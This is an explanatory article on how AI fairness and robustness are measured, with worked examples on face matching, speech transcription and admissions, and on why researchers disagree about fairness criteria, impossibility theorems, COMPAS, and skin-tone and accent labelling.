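# Whether AI fairness and robustness metrics have agreed definitions, and why researchers disagree

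## What fairness and robustness metrics measure

Fairness metrics compare how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system works for different groups of people, such as women and men, or speakers with different accents. Robustness metrics measure how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs change, for example when a photograph is blurred or a microphone picks up traffic noise. Neither fairness nor robustness has a universally accepted definition. Researchers who test face and speech recognition commonly report the same few error rates for each group, but they disagree about which of those rates should be equal, how large a gap matters and when a gap is unfair.

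### Errors in face matching

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a set of numbers called a template, then compares two templates to produce a similarity score. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system reports that both photographs show the same person if the score is above it. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of error the system can make. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

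An airport gate might compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph. If testers run 10,000 comparisons between photographs of different people and 10 score above the threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is 10 divided by 10,000, or 0.1%. If they also run 1,000 comparisons in which both photographs show the same person and 20 score below the threshold, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 2%.

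A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but more false non-matches. At the gate, a false match lets someone travel on another person's passport, while a false non-match sends the rightful holder to a queue. When police search for a suspect, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Because error rates depend on the threshold, a rate means little unless the threshold is known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from companies and researchers around the world. For the false match figures in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000.

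To split the rates by group, testers repeat the same division with only that group's comparisons. Suppose that half of the gate's test comparisons came from within group A and half from within group B:

| | Different-person comparisons | False matches | FMR | Same-person comparisons | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Group B | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
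| Everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The overall FMR of 0.1% describes neither group. False matches are four times as common in group B, while false non-matches are equally common in both. (Counts as small as two and eight could also differ by luck, which is one reason why the number of people in a test matters.)

### Errors in transcription

Testers measure a speech recognition system's errors by comparing its transcript with a reference transcript made by a person. The word error rate (WER) is the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that would turn one transcript into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference.

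The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a recorded telephone call. The caller spoke thirteen words, including "left the portable phone upstairs", which the system transcribed as "love to portable form of stores". The full transcript has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, which is ten errors over thirteen words, or a word error rate (WER) of 76.9%. Inserted words add to the errors but not to the number of words spoken, so the rate can exceed 100%. If a caller says "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", the WER is 200%.

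Even this count depends on conventions, because testers usually standardize both transcripts before scoring, for instance by treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same or removing fillers such as "um". The caller in the textbook example said "um" once. Without it, the same output has ten errors over twelve words, and the WER rises to 83.3%.

A group's word error rate (WER) is the total number of errors for all its speakers divided by the total number of words they spoke. If speakers with one accent produce 800 errors in 10,000 words and speakers with another produce 1,600 in the same number, the rates are 8% and 16%. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, found that the most common practice is to report these rates side by side, without combining them into a single fairness score. This is about as close as the field comes to a shared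 method. Reporting the rates separately shows large gaps between groups that a good overall WER can hide.

### Disparity, metric, criterion and unfairness

Much of the confusion in debates about fairness comes from running together four different things.

A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups. The difference between the gate's false match rates of 0.04% and 0.16% is a disparity, and a tester can report it without claiming that the gate is unfair to anyone.

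A *fairness metric* is a number, calculated from a system's results, that compares groups. Several can be calculated from the gate's results. The difference between the two false match rates is 0.12 percentage points, which sounds negligible, but the higher rate is four times the lower. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the general point that choosing between a difference and a ratio may affect the result, even though the choice seems innocuous.

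A *fairness criterion* is a condition a system must meet to count as fair, and a metric measures how far the system is from meeting it. The gate meets the criterion of equal false non-match rates but not that of equal false match rates. The table does not show which criterion the gate should meet.

Calling a disparity unfair is a moral judgement that needs reasons from outside the data, including who bears the errors, how the errors harm them, and whether anything justifies the disparity. Sometimes a good system should produce a disparity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common in one sex. Doctors would not want a diagnostic system to predict it equally often in women and men.

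A disparity can still be evidence of unfairness or discrimination. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not itself unfair, but gives important reasons to suspect unfairness. European Union law treats statistics similarly in cases of discrimination, which is a legal concept rather than a moral one. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to discrimination, but it can help shift the burden of proof to the accused organization, which must then show that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

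Researchers do not consistently distinguish these ideas. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the problem persists. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), for example, uses "disparity" as the name of a formula, the highest group error rate minus the lowest, which other researchers would call a metric. A more serious mistake is to treat the absence of a measured gap as fairness itself. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, in *How is fairness measured in practice?*, reviewed 312 articles about the fairness of predictive algorithms on real-world data and judged that 254 (81.4%) made this mistake.

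The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* says that scholars often talk past one another because they have not made clear what they take fairness to require. People disagreed about that long before computers. The textbook chapter *Fairness* uses the example of a group dividing a pie they baked together. They could cut equal slices, or give more to whoever did the most baking, or more to whoever is hungriest. Each rule has a sensible reason behind it but looks unfair to someone who prefers another.

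### A first sense of robustness

Suppose the testers at the gate repeat their 1,000 same-person comparisons with slightly blurred photographs, and the FNMR rises from 2% to 6%. That rise of four percentage points is a simple robustness metric. For a speech system, testers could compare the WER in a quiet room and in a busy café.

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness in a way that fits both cases, as a trained model's ability to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input data. These changes may be accidental, like bad lighting, or adversarial, meaning that someone has altered the input on purpose to mislead the system. The changes need to be specified because a result for one kind does not carry over to the rest, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) points out; a gate that copes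 with blur, for example, may still fail in dim light.

This is only a working definition. Robustness also has competing definitions, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call the notion "conceptually ambiguous" in *Lost in Vagueness*.

### How much disagreement there is

When Meta AI (2022) published three sets of fairness tests for computer vision systems, it acknowledged that "there is no universal definition of fairness" and that a few numbers cannot sum up whether a system is fair. It released the tests anyway, arguing that researchers need reproducible assessments to make progress. This common position is defensible because a measurement can be useful to people who disagree about what it proves.

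Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, found more than twenty definitions of fairness from the preceding few years and no clear agreement on which to apply in each situation. They applied the most prominent ones to a single case and found it fair by some and unfair by others. Narayanan (2018), in *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, argued that the definitions are "laden with values and politics", so disputes that look mathematical are often about what people owe one another. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) and Grazioso and colleagues (late 2026) still report that there is no universal definition.

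These counts make the disagreement look wider than it is in one respect, because most researchers use a small common set of metrics. Putman and colleagues found 144 mathematically distinct metrics in their 312 articles, but 60 of them are calculated from the same simple table of right and wrong yes-or-no decisions, and those 60 account for about 80% of all uses. Many of the rest are rarely used variants.

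In 235 of the reviewed articles (75.3%), researchers supported their choice of metric by citing earlier work that had used it, without evidence that it suited their own case. Only fifteen articles offered such evidence, and none involved the people the algorithm would be used to assess. A metric's popularity is therefore weak evidence that researchers agree on what fairness requires. The review covers predictive algorithms in many fields, and nine in ten of its articles concern yes-or-no predictions, so it applies more directly to face matching than to transcription.

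The hardest part of the problem is that some criteria exclude one another, and adding more metrics would not help with that. When the base rate (how common the true condition is) differs between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot meet all the popular criteria at once.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but Grazioso and colleagues note that it does not specify how to measure bias. The Act also requires an appropriate level of robustness, but Tamponi and colleagues object that it gives no metrics or acceptable limits. Biometric testers do have an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, for measuring differences between demographic groups, but a common way of reporting these differences does not show whether they are unfair.

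*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that American researchers who studied educational and hiring tests between 1966 and 1976, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, worked out several of the mathematical fairness criteria now applied to AI and discovered that some of them conflict. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that a fair test should select the same share of capable candidates from every group. She later called the results of that research "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair.

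### Where researchers part ways

Anyone measuring the fairness of a system like the airport gate has to decide what should be equal between groups: the error rates, the share of people accepted, or how often a positive result is correct. They must then choose the groups and find enough people in each. For a face matcher, they must also set the threshold, choose which pairs of people to compare, and then decide whether to combine the group rates into one score and by which formula.

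Image systems that label people or describe scenes make other kinds of mistakes and need other measures. Testers of speech systems have to agree on what counts as an error before they can compare results across speakers. Testing robustness also requires choosing which disturbances to use and how severe to make them. Researchers disagree about how much a better dataset would help, because more varied photographs or recordings can narrow a gap between groups or help measure it more accurately, but they don't show whether any remaining gap is unfair or who should have the authority to decide.

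## Choosing what must be equal between groups

Suppose a college uses an AI system to choose applicants for a demanding course, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would pass the course if admitted, and in group B, 20 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the system accepts 80% of the applicants who would pass (the true positive rate) and 10% of those who would fail (the false positive rate).

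| | Would pass | Accepted, would pass | Would fail | Accepted, would fail | Total accepted | Share of accepted who would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 89% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 24 | 67% |

Applicants who would pass have the same chance of a place in either group. But group A gets almost twice as many places, and 89% of the applicants accepted from group A would pass, compared with only 67% of those from group B. Whether the system counts as fair depends on which of these figures should be equal.

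### Equality between groups

In the formulas below, P(yes | A) is the probability that the system outputs yes for a member of group A. Any other condition after the bar limits the comparison to people who meet it.

*Demographic parity*, which some researchers call statistical parity or independence, requires the system to accept the same share of each group:

P(yes | A) = P(yes | B)

The college's system accepts 45% of group A and 24% of group B, so it fails this criterion by 21 percentage points. Someone who thinks each group should get its share of an opportunity would want the criterion to be met. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Researchers often allow some tolerance, using a rule borrowed from US labour law. Under this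 80% rule, which Communications of the ACM's *Finding the Fairness in AI* describes, the lower acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the higher. Group B's rate is 53% of group A's, so the system fails this test too.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, the college could satisfy it by accepting 45 strong applicants from group A and 45 applicants at random from group B. Second, a flawless system would violate it, because it would accept the 50 applicants from group A and the 20 from group B who would pass.

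They propose *equalized odds* instead, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(yes | would pass, A) = P(yes | would pass, B)

P(yes | would fail, A) = P(yes | would fail, B)

The college's system meets this criterion exactly, and so would a flawless one. The criterion is also called error rate balance or separation. It appeals to the people whom the system judges, because it protects them from facing a higher risk of error due to their group. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data, because a system that is accurate only for the majority does not meet it. But a developer can also equalize the rates by making the system worse for the group it serves better, which philosophers call levelling down. *Equal opportunity* keeps only the first equation. It protects people who deserve a benefit, such as borrowers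 who would repay a loan, and ignores errors that favour people who do not deserve it.

*Predictive parity* reverses the condition and requires a yes to be right equally often in each group:

P(would pass | yes, A) = P(would pass | yes, B)

The college's system misses predictive parity by 22 points. People who act on a system's results have the most reason to want predictive parity, because without it the same result is stronger evidence about one group than about the other. Lecturers at the college might learn to expect less of the students from group B.

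*Calibration* extends the idea from yes-or-no answers to scores. For every score *s*, it requires

P(would pass | score *s*, A) = P(would pass | score *s*, B)

A stricter version also requires the score to be the true probability, so that of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% would pass in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) compares calibration with demographic parity using decisions about detaining defendants before trial. Demographic parity would mean detaining the same share of each racial group. Calibration would mean that, among defendants with the same score, the same share of each group would reoffend if released. Researchers group predictive parity and calibration under the term sufficiency, but a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. If most accepted applicants score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, acceptances will be correct more often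 in the first group.

### Equality between individuals

A system can satisfy a group criterion and still treat particular people badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore propose *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. For yes-or-no decisions, one version of their condition is

|P(yes | person *x*) − P(yes | person *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

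where *d* is a number that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a place may differ by at most ten percentage points.

Choosing *d* is difficult because someone has to decide, for instance, whether a grade from a struggling school is worth the same as one from a good school. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could set the measure, and that it should be public and open to revision. Their proposal makes the disagreement easier to see but does not settle it.

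*Counterfactual fairness* compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require the probability of each result to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. For someone in group A with known characteristics *x*, that means

P(yes if in A | *x*, A) = P(yes if in B | *x*, A)

Both sides describe the same person. Only the imagined group changes, along with anything that group membership causes.

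Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race to set prices. This pricing violates counterfactual fairness because a customer's chance of owning a red car, and so the price, would have been different if their race had been different. The criterion is a natural one for someone who suspects discrimination and wants to know what would have happened if the person's race had been different. But the tester needs a causal model of how race affects everything else the insurer records, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying one involves strong assumptions.

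### Why the group criteria conflict

If the college still accepted 16 of the 20 people in group B who would pass, it would have to cut the wrongly accepted applicants from eight to two for a yes to be right 89% of the time, as in group A. The false positive rate would then be 2.5% in group B and 10% in group A, which breaks equalized odds. The college could instead reach demographic parity by accepting 45 people from group B, but at most 20 of them would pass, so a yes would be right no more than 44% of the time.

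A better algorithm would not remove the conflict unless it made almost no mistakes. Chouldechova shows that the quantities obey a single equation in every group:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of yes answers that are right. The equation implies that if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the system produces no false positives. Such a system has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, so it can satisfy all three equalities even if it misses many people who deserve a yes.

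Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They combine the strict version of calibration with two "balance" conditions. The first requires people who turn out positive to have the same average score in each group, and the second requires the same for people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

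Demographic parity also conflicts with the others. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. The college example shows the conflict between independence and separation. When the error rates are equal, the gap in acceptance rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, or 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.21. The gap would be zero only if the base rates were equal or the system accepted people who would fail as readily as people who would pass.

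### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica called it biased against Black people. As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers found that its scores were calibrated.

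The two sides applied different criteria to the same results. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. With base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfied predictive parity would necessarily have some imbalance in its error rates. A large imbalance remained even at the higher "high risk" threshold preferred by critics, who had said ProPublica's threshold was too low.

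The mathematics does not show which side was right about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think the answer depends on what a high score leads to. Extra false positives for Black defendants seem unfair if the result is prison, but not if it is an offer of helpful services. The base rates are also open to question. Recidivism data usually record arrests, and Kusner and colleagues point out that a more heavily policed neighbourhood will have more arrests even if its residents break the law no more often. Equalized odds and predictive parity both treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so neither would detect that problem.

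### Replies to the impossibility results

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few organizations demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations that meet all three conditions when base rates are less than 20 points apart.

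Even the college, where the groups' pass rates differ by 30 points, could keep the gap on each measure below five points by being far more cautious. Suppose it accepts 20 of the 50 applicants who would pass in group A and 8 of the 20 in group B, and wrongly accepts two people from group A and one from group B. The true positive rate is then 40% in both groups, the false positive rates are 4% and 1.25%, and 91% and 89% of those accepted would pass. However, the college now turns away 60% of the people who would have passed, and applicants who would fail are about three times as likely to be accepted in group A as in group B.

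Bell and colleagues also tested real data, including Ukrainian school examinations. In mathematics, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils were 12 points apart, they found solutions for selecting anything from 5% to 90% of pupils. In Ukrainian, they found no solution, although the base rates of girls and boys were only six points apart. The successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used the true outcomes to search for suitable selections. A system selecting pupils in advance would not have those outcomes, and might be unable to find a solution even where one exists.

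Other papers change the assumptions behind the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration into a criterion they call Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together if people adjust their behaviour to the decision rule. That may help with decisions about loans or crime, but not with face matching, because incentives cannot change whether two photographs show the same person.

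Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, replies more radically that most of the conflicting criteria were never requirements of fairness. He imagines giving each person a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better from the available information.

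In Hedden's example, room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The error rates still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
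| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates all of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers except calibration. Since it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, he concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness, although violating them may still be evidence of unfairness.

Critics object to both the example and the exception for calibration. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argues that a lack of calibration is unfair only in some cases. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. The reasoning, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that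 a score may be calibrated for women and men, or for Black and white people, but only a perfectly accurate algorithm is calibrated for every group a person belongs to.

Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It is less useful for judging face or speech recognition, because it relies on an algorithm that nobody could improve. That algorithm makes more errors in Room B because the coins there are harder to predict. A speech system, by contrast, may make more errors with one accent because its developers collected too few recordings of it. Lazar and Stone, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, offer a standard that fits these systems better. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably harming its predictions for others.

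### Face and voice matching

Researchers disagree about whether equalized odds applies to biometric systems. Howard and colleagues say that the target of face recognition, which they describe as facial similarity, is often hard to establish independently of the algorithm's output. They say this rules out criteria based on separation or sufficiency. Lin and colleagues say equalized odds is "particularly relevant" to systems that verify identity with a threshold, as many voice-based logins do.

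The disagreement comes from describing the target in two ways. An algorithm's similarity score can't be checked against an independent answer, because nobody can look up how similar two faces are. But testers who know who is in each photograph can check whether two photographs show the same person. The false match rate (FMR) is the false positive rate for that question, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the false negative rate, so a matcher with equal FMRs and equal FNMRs across groups satisfies equalized odds. Howard and colleagues compare these two rates in their own study, so they use separation in practice while rejecting it by name. Their objection is stronger once a system is in use, because people may never learn whether a particular match was wrong.

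The impossibility theorems allow a system to satisfy equalized odds alone. A conflict arises only if someone also demands predictive parity. Predictive parity depends heavily on how people use a face matcher, because the use determines the base rate, which is the share of comparisons that involve the same person. In a laboratory test, the testers choose that share. At an airport gate, almost every traveller is genuine, so nearly every match is correct, whatever the group.

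In a police search, by contrast, an investigator deciding whether to trust a match needs to know how likely it is to be right, which can't be calculated from the error rates alone. The gate in the earlier example had an FMR of 0.04% for group A and 0.16% for group B, and an FNMR of 2% for both. If police used the same threshold to compare a suspect's photograph with one other picture of the suspect and 10,000 pictures of strangers from the same group, they would get, on average, about four false matches in group A and sixteen in group B. A match would be right about 20% of the time in group A and 6% in group B.

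### Transcripts and voices

The survey by Lin and colleagues sets out seven definitions of fairness for speech technology:

- *Fairness through unawareness*: removing an explicit label such as "female" does not change the output.
- *Demographic parity*: decisions or scores have the same distribution in every group.
- *Equalized odds*, with equal opportunity as a special case.
- *Counterfactual fairness*, with a substitute test that alters recordings.
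- *Robustness as fairness*: gaps between groups stay small when noise or a poor connection degrades the sound.
- *Output association equality*: some property of the output, such as its sentiment or sound quality, is the same on average for every group.
- *Validity and contestability*: the label that the system predicts measures the intended thing equally well in every group, and people can challenge the task itself.

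Neither predictive parity nor calibration is on the list. Unawareness, which means withholding group labels from the model, achieves little for speech because accent and voice quality can still reveal a speaker's group.

A transcript also isn't a yes-or-no output, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalized odds still applies, because it covers outputs of any kind. For transcription, it would require the system to produce each possible transcript equally often when people from different groups say the same words. Testing this directly would take many speakers from each group reading the same script. Lin and colleagues instead suggest turning the output into yes-or-no results, either by checking whether each transcript's word error rate (WER) is below a threshold or by applying the criterion to individual words or other small units.

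Whether a system counts as fair can depend on which measure must be equal between groups. Suppose that two groups of speakers each record ten sentences of ten words, and that every error is a wrong word. In group A, each transcript has one error. In group B, eight transcripts are perfect and two have five errors each. Both groups have a word error rate (WER) of 10%, but the share of transcripts with at least one error is 100% in group A and 20% in group B.

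| What counts as success | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| A correct word | 90% | 90% |
| A transcript with a WER of 10% or less | 100% | 80% |
| A perfect transcript | 0% | 80% |

The system treats the groups equally, favours group A or favours group B, depending on what counts as success. One wrong word in every sentence may not matter much when someone is searching an archive of recordings, but it could be dangerous in a doctor's notes.

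Counterfactual fairness is even harder to adapt. A tester would need to know how the same speaker would have sounded as a member of another group, with everything unrelated to group membership unchanged. Lin and colleagues say no causal model of speech can supply this, because demographic traits are physically entangled with a speaker's identity and vocal tract. Testers can use voice conversion software to make a recording sound more typically male, for example, and see whether the transcript changes. But the software alters more than the intended trait and leaves detectable traces in the sound. If the transcript gets worse, the system may be reacting to those traces rather than to the speaker's apparent sex. If the transcript stays the same, the conversion may have changed too little to test the system.

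## Choosing the groups and sampling enough people

After deciding what should be equal, a tester has to decide which groups to compare. The tester could divide travellers at the airport gate by sex, skin tone, age or country of birth, and the same results might show a large disparity when divided one way and none when divided another. Dividing the groups further leaves fewer people in each, which makes it harder to tell a real disparity from chance.

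### Race and gender labels

Labels for race and gender can come from the people themselves, from observers who look at a photograph, or from records. NIST takes sex from the records attached to its photographs and uses country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. This puts some people in the wrong group. For example, a woman born in Norway to Somali parents would be grouped with other people born in Norway.

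In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) say the choice between self-reported labels and observers' labels depends on what the tester wants to know. Self-reported labels show how a system works for people with a particular identity, while observers' labels show how it works for people who look a particular way. Self-reports cost more to collect, and they don't exist for photographs of strangers or computer-generated faces.

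People within one racial category can look very different, as Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades*, so results for lighter-skinned Black people may not hold for darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also vary between countries and change over time. Even researchers who study the same question name the groups differently. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, note that some papers write "Indian" where others write "South Asian", and that "Asian" often means East Asian. Race is still the right label when the concern is racial discrimination, but many vision researchers now prefer to compare people by skin tone.

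### Skin tone scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the most common skin-type scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Type I is pale skin that always burns and never tans, and Type VI is very dark skin that never burns. The scale originally had four types, with Types V and VI added later to cover more people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. It still describes light skin in more detail than dark skin. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, count three types for white skin, two for brown and only one for black.

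The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale to cover a wider range of skin tones. Annotators compare the person in a photograph with ten colour samples and choose the closest. An older scale, by Felix von Luschan, has 36 shades, which Schumann and colleagues consider too many for annotators to tell apart reliably.

Software can also measure skin colour directly. One common measure, the individual typology angle (ITA), combines the lightness of the skin pixels, *L*, with their yellowness, *b*:

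ITA = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. Some testers also record hue, because equally light skin can vary in how red or yellow it is. These measurements remove the annotator's judgement but not the effect of the camera. Schumann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting alters the pixels, so the same person can get different values in different photographs.

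Annotators often disagree about a person's exact skin tone, but usually by only one tone. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same tone on the ten-tone Monk scale only 38.8% of the time, but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.939. It was this high because it measures disagreement relative to the differences between people, and one tone is small compared with the range from very light to very dark skin. The labels are good enough to separate light from dark skin, but not to support a separate error rate for each of the ten tones.

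Skin tone labels also depend on the image and the annotator. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that annotators agreed more when they saw a face than when they saw only skin. This may be because a face suggests a race, which earlier research has shown can influence how people perceive skin tone. If so, some of the agreement reflects perceived race rather than skin tone.

Schumann and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same images. The two groups' labels differed significantly on three images, and the Indian photographers tended to choose lighter tones. Because each image was tested separately, a few such differences could arise by chance, but a larger experiment with trained annotators in five regions also found systematic regional differences. Schumann and colleagues recommend collecting more labels for each image, from annotators with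 varied backgrounds.

### Grouping speakers

For speech, the tester has to choose whether to group people by accent, dialect or first language. Accent refers to pronunciation, while dialect also covers grammar and vocabulary. First language is a separate label because two people who grew up speaking Arabic may have very different accents in English. *CASPER* (2025), a dataset of spontaneous conversations, records accent and first language separately, as reported by the speakers, and warns that the numbers for the two may not match. About 14% of its 208 speakers named no accent.

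Lin and colleagues report that voice assistants often fail for people who stutter, and may cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. A single "disabled" group would combine people affected by these two different faults, along with people whose disability doesn't affect their speech. Age also affects speech, but datasets often have too few older speakers to compare. CASPER, for example, has at most one speaker in their fifties and one in their sixties.

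### Gender Shades

In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is female or male, which is a different task from matching two photographs. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had a high share of women. They and a third annotator labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist settled the skin types. The annotators based the gender labels on names, titles and appearance, and used only "female" and "male". Buolamwini and Gebru counted Fitzpatrick Types I to III as lighter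 and IV to VI as darker, partly so that an error of one type would seldom change someone's group.

The programs made these errors:

| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
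| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its other figures fit only if they are the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong.)

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and about 72% of the errors. Combining skin tone and gender also changed how to interpret comparisons based on only one of them. Face++ made far more errors on darker skin than on lighter skin, but the whole gap came from its results for women. It did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so the gap did not reflect a general difficulty with dark skin.

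Skin type was strongly correlated with country, and the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were more consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else, so photograph quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the programs' training data.

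### Casual Conversations

Meta built its Casual Conversations datasets from videos of paid participants who agreed to this use. The first, by Hazirbas and colleagues, contains 45,186 videos of 3,011 adults in five US cities. Participants stated their own age and gender. Only 0.1% chose "other" as their gender, which is about three people and far too few to estimate an error rate for that group.

Hazirbas and colleagues did not label ethnicity because a person's apparent ethnicity may differ from their actual one. Instead, eight raters judged each participant's Fitzpatrick skin type. A vote the rater marked as uncertain counted as half, and the type with the highest total became the label. Combining votes reduces the influence of any one rater, but the final label doesn't show how close the vote was. The dataset also marks videos filmed in dim light, so testers can check whether a disparity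 by skin tone persists when the lighting is similar.

*Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) added transcripts to the videos and found significant differences in word error rate (WER) between skin tones. Skin tone is not audible, and the paper acknowledges that it is a poor way to group speakers. It is probably a proxy for something audible, such as accent or dialect, but the comparison relied on the dataset's existing labels for gender, age and skin tone.

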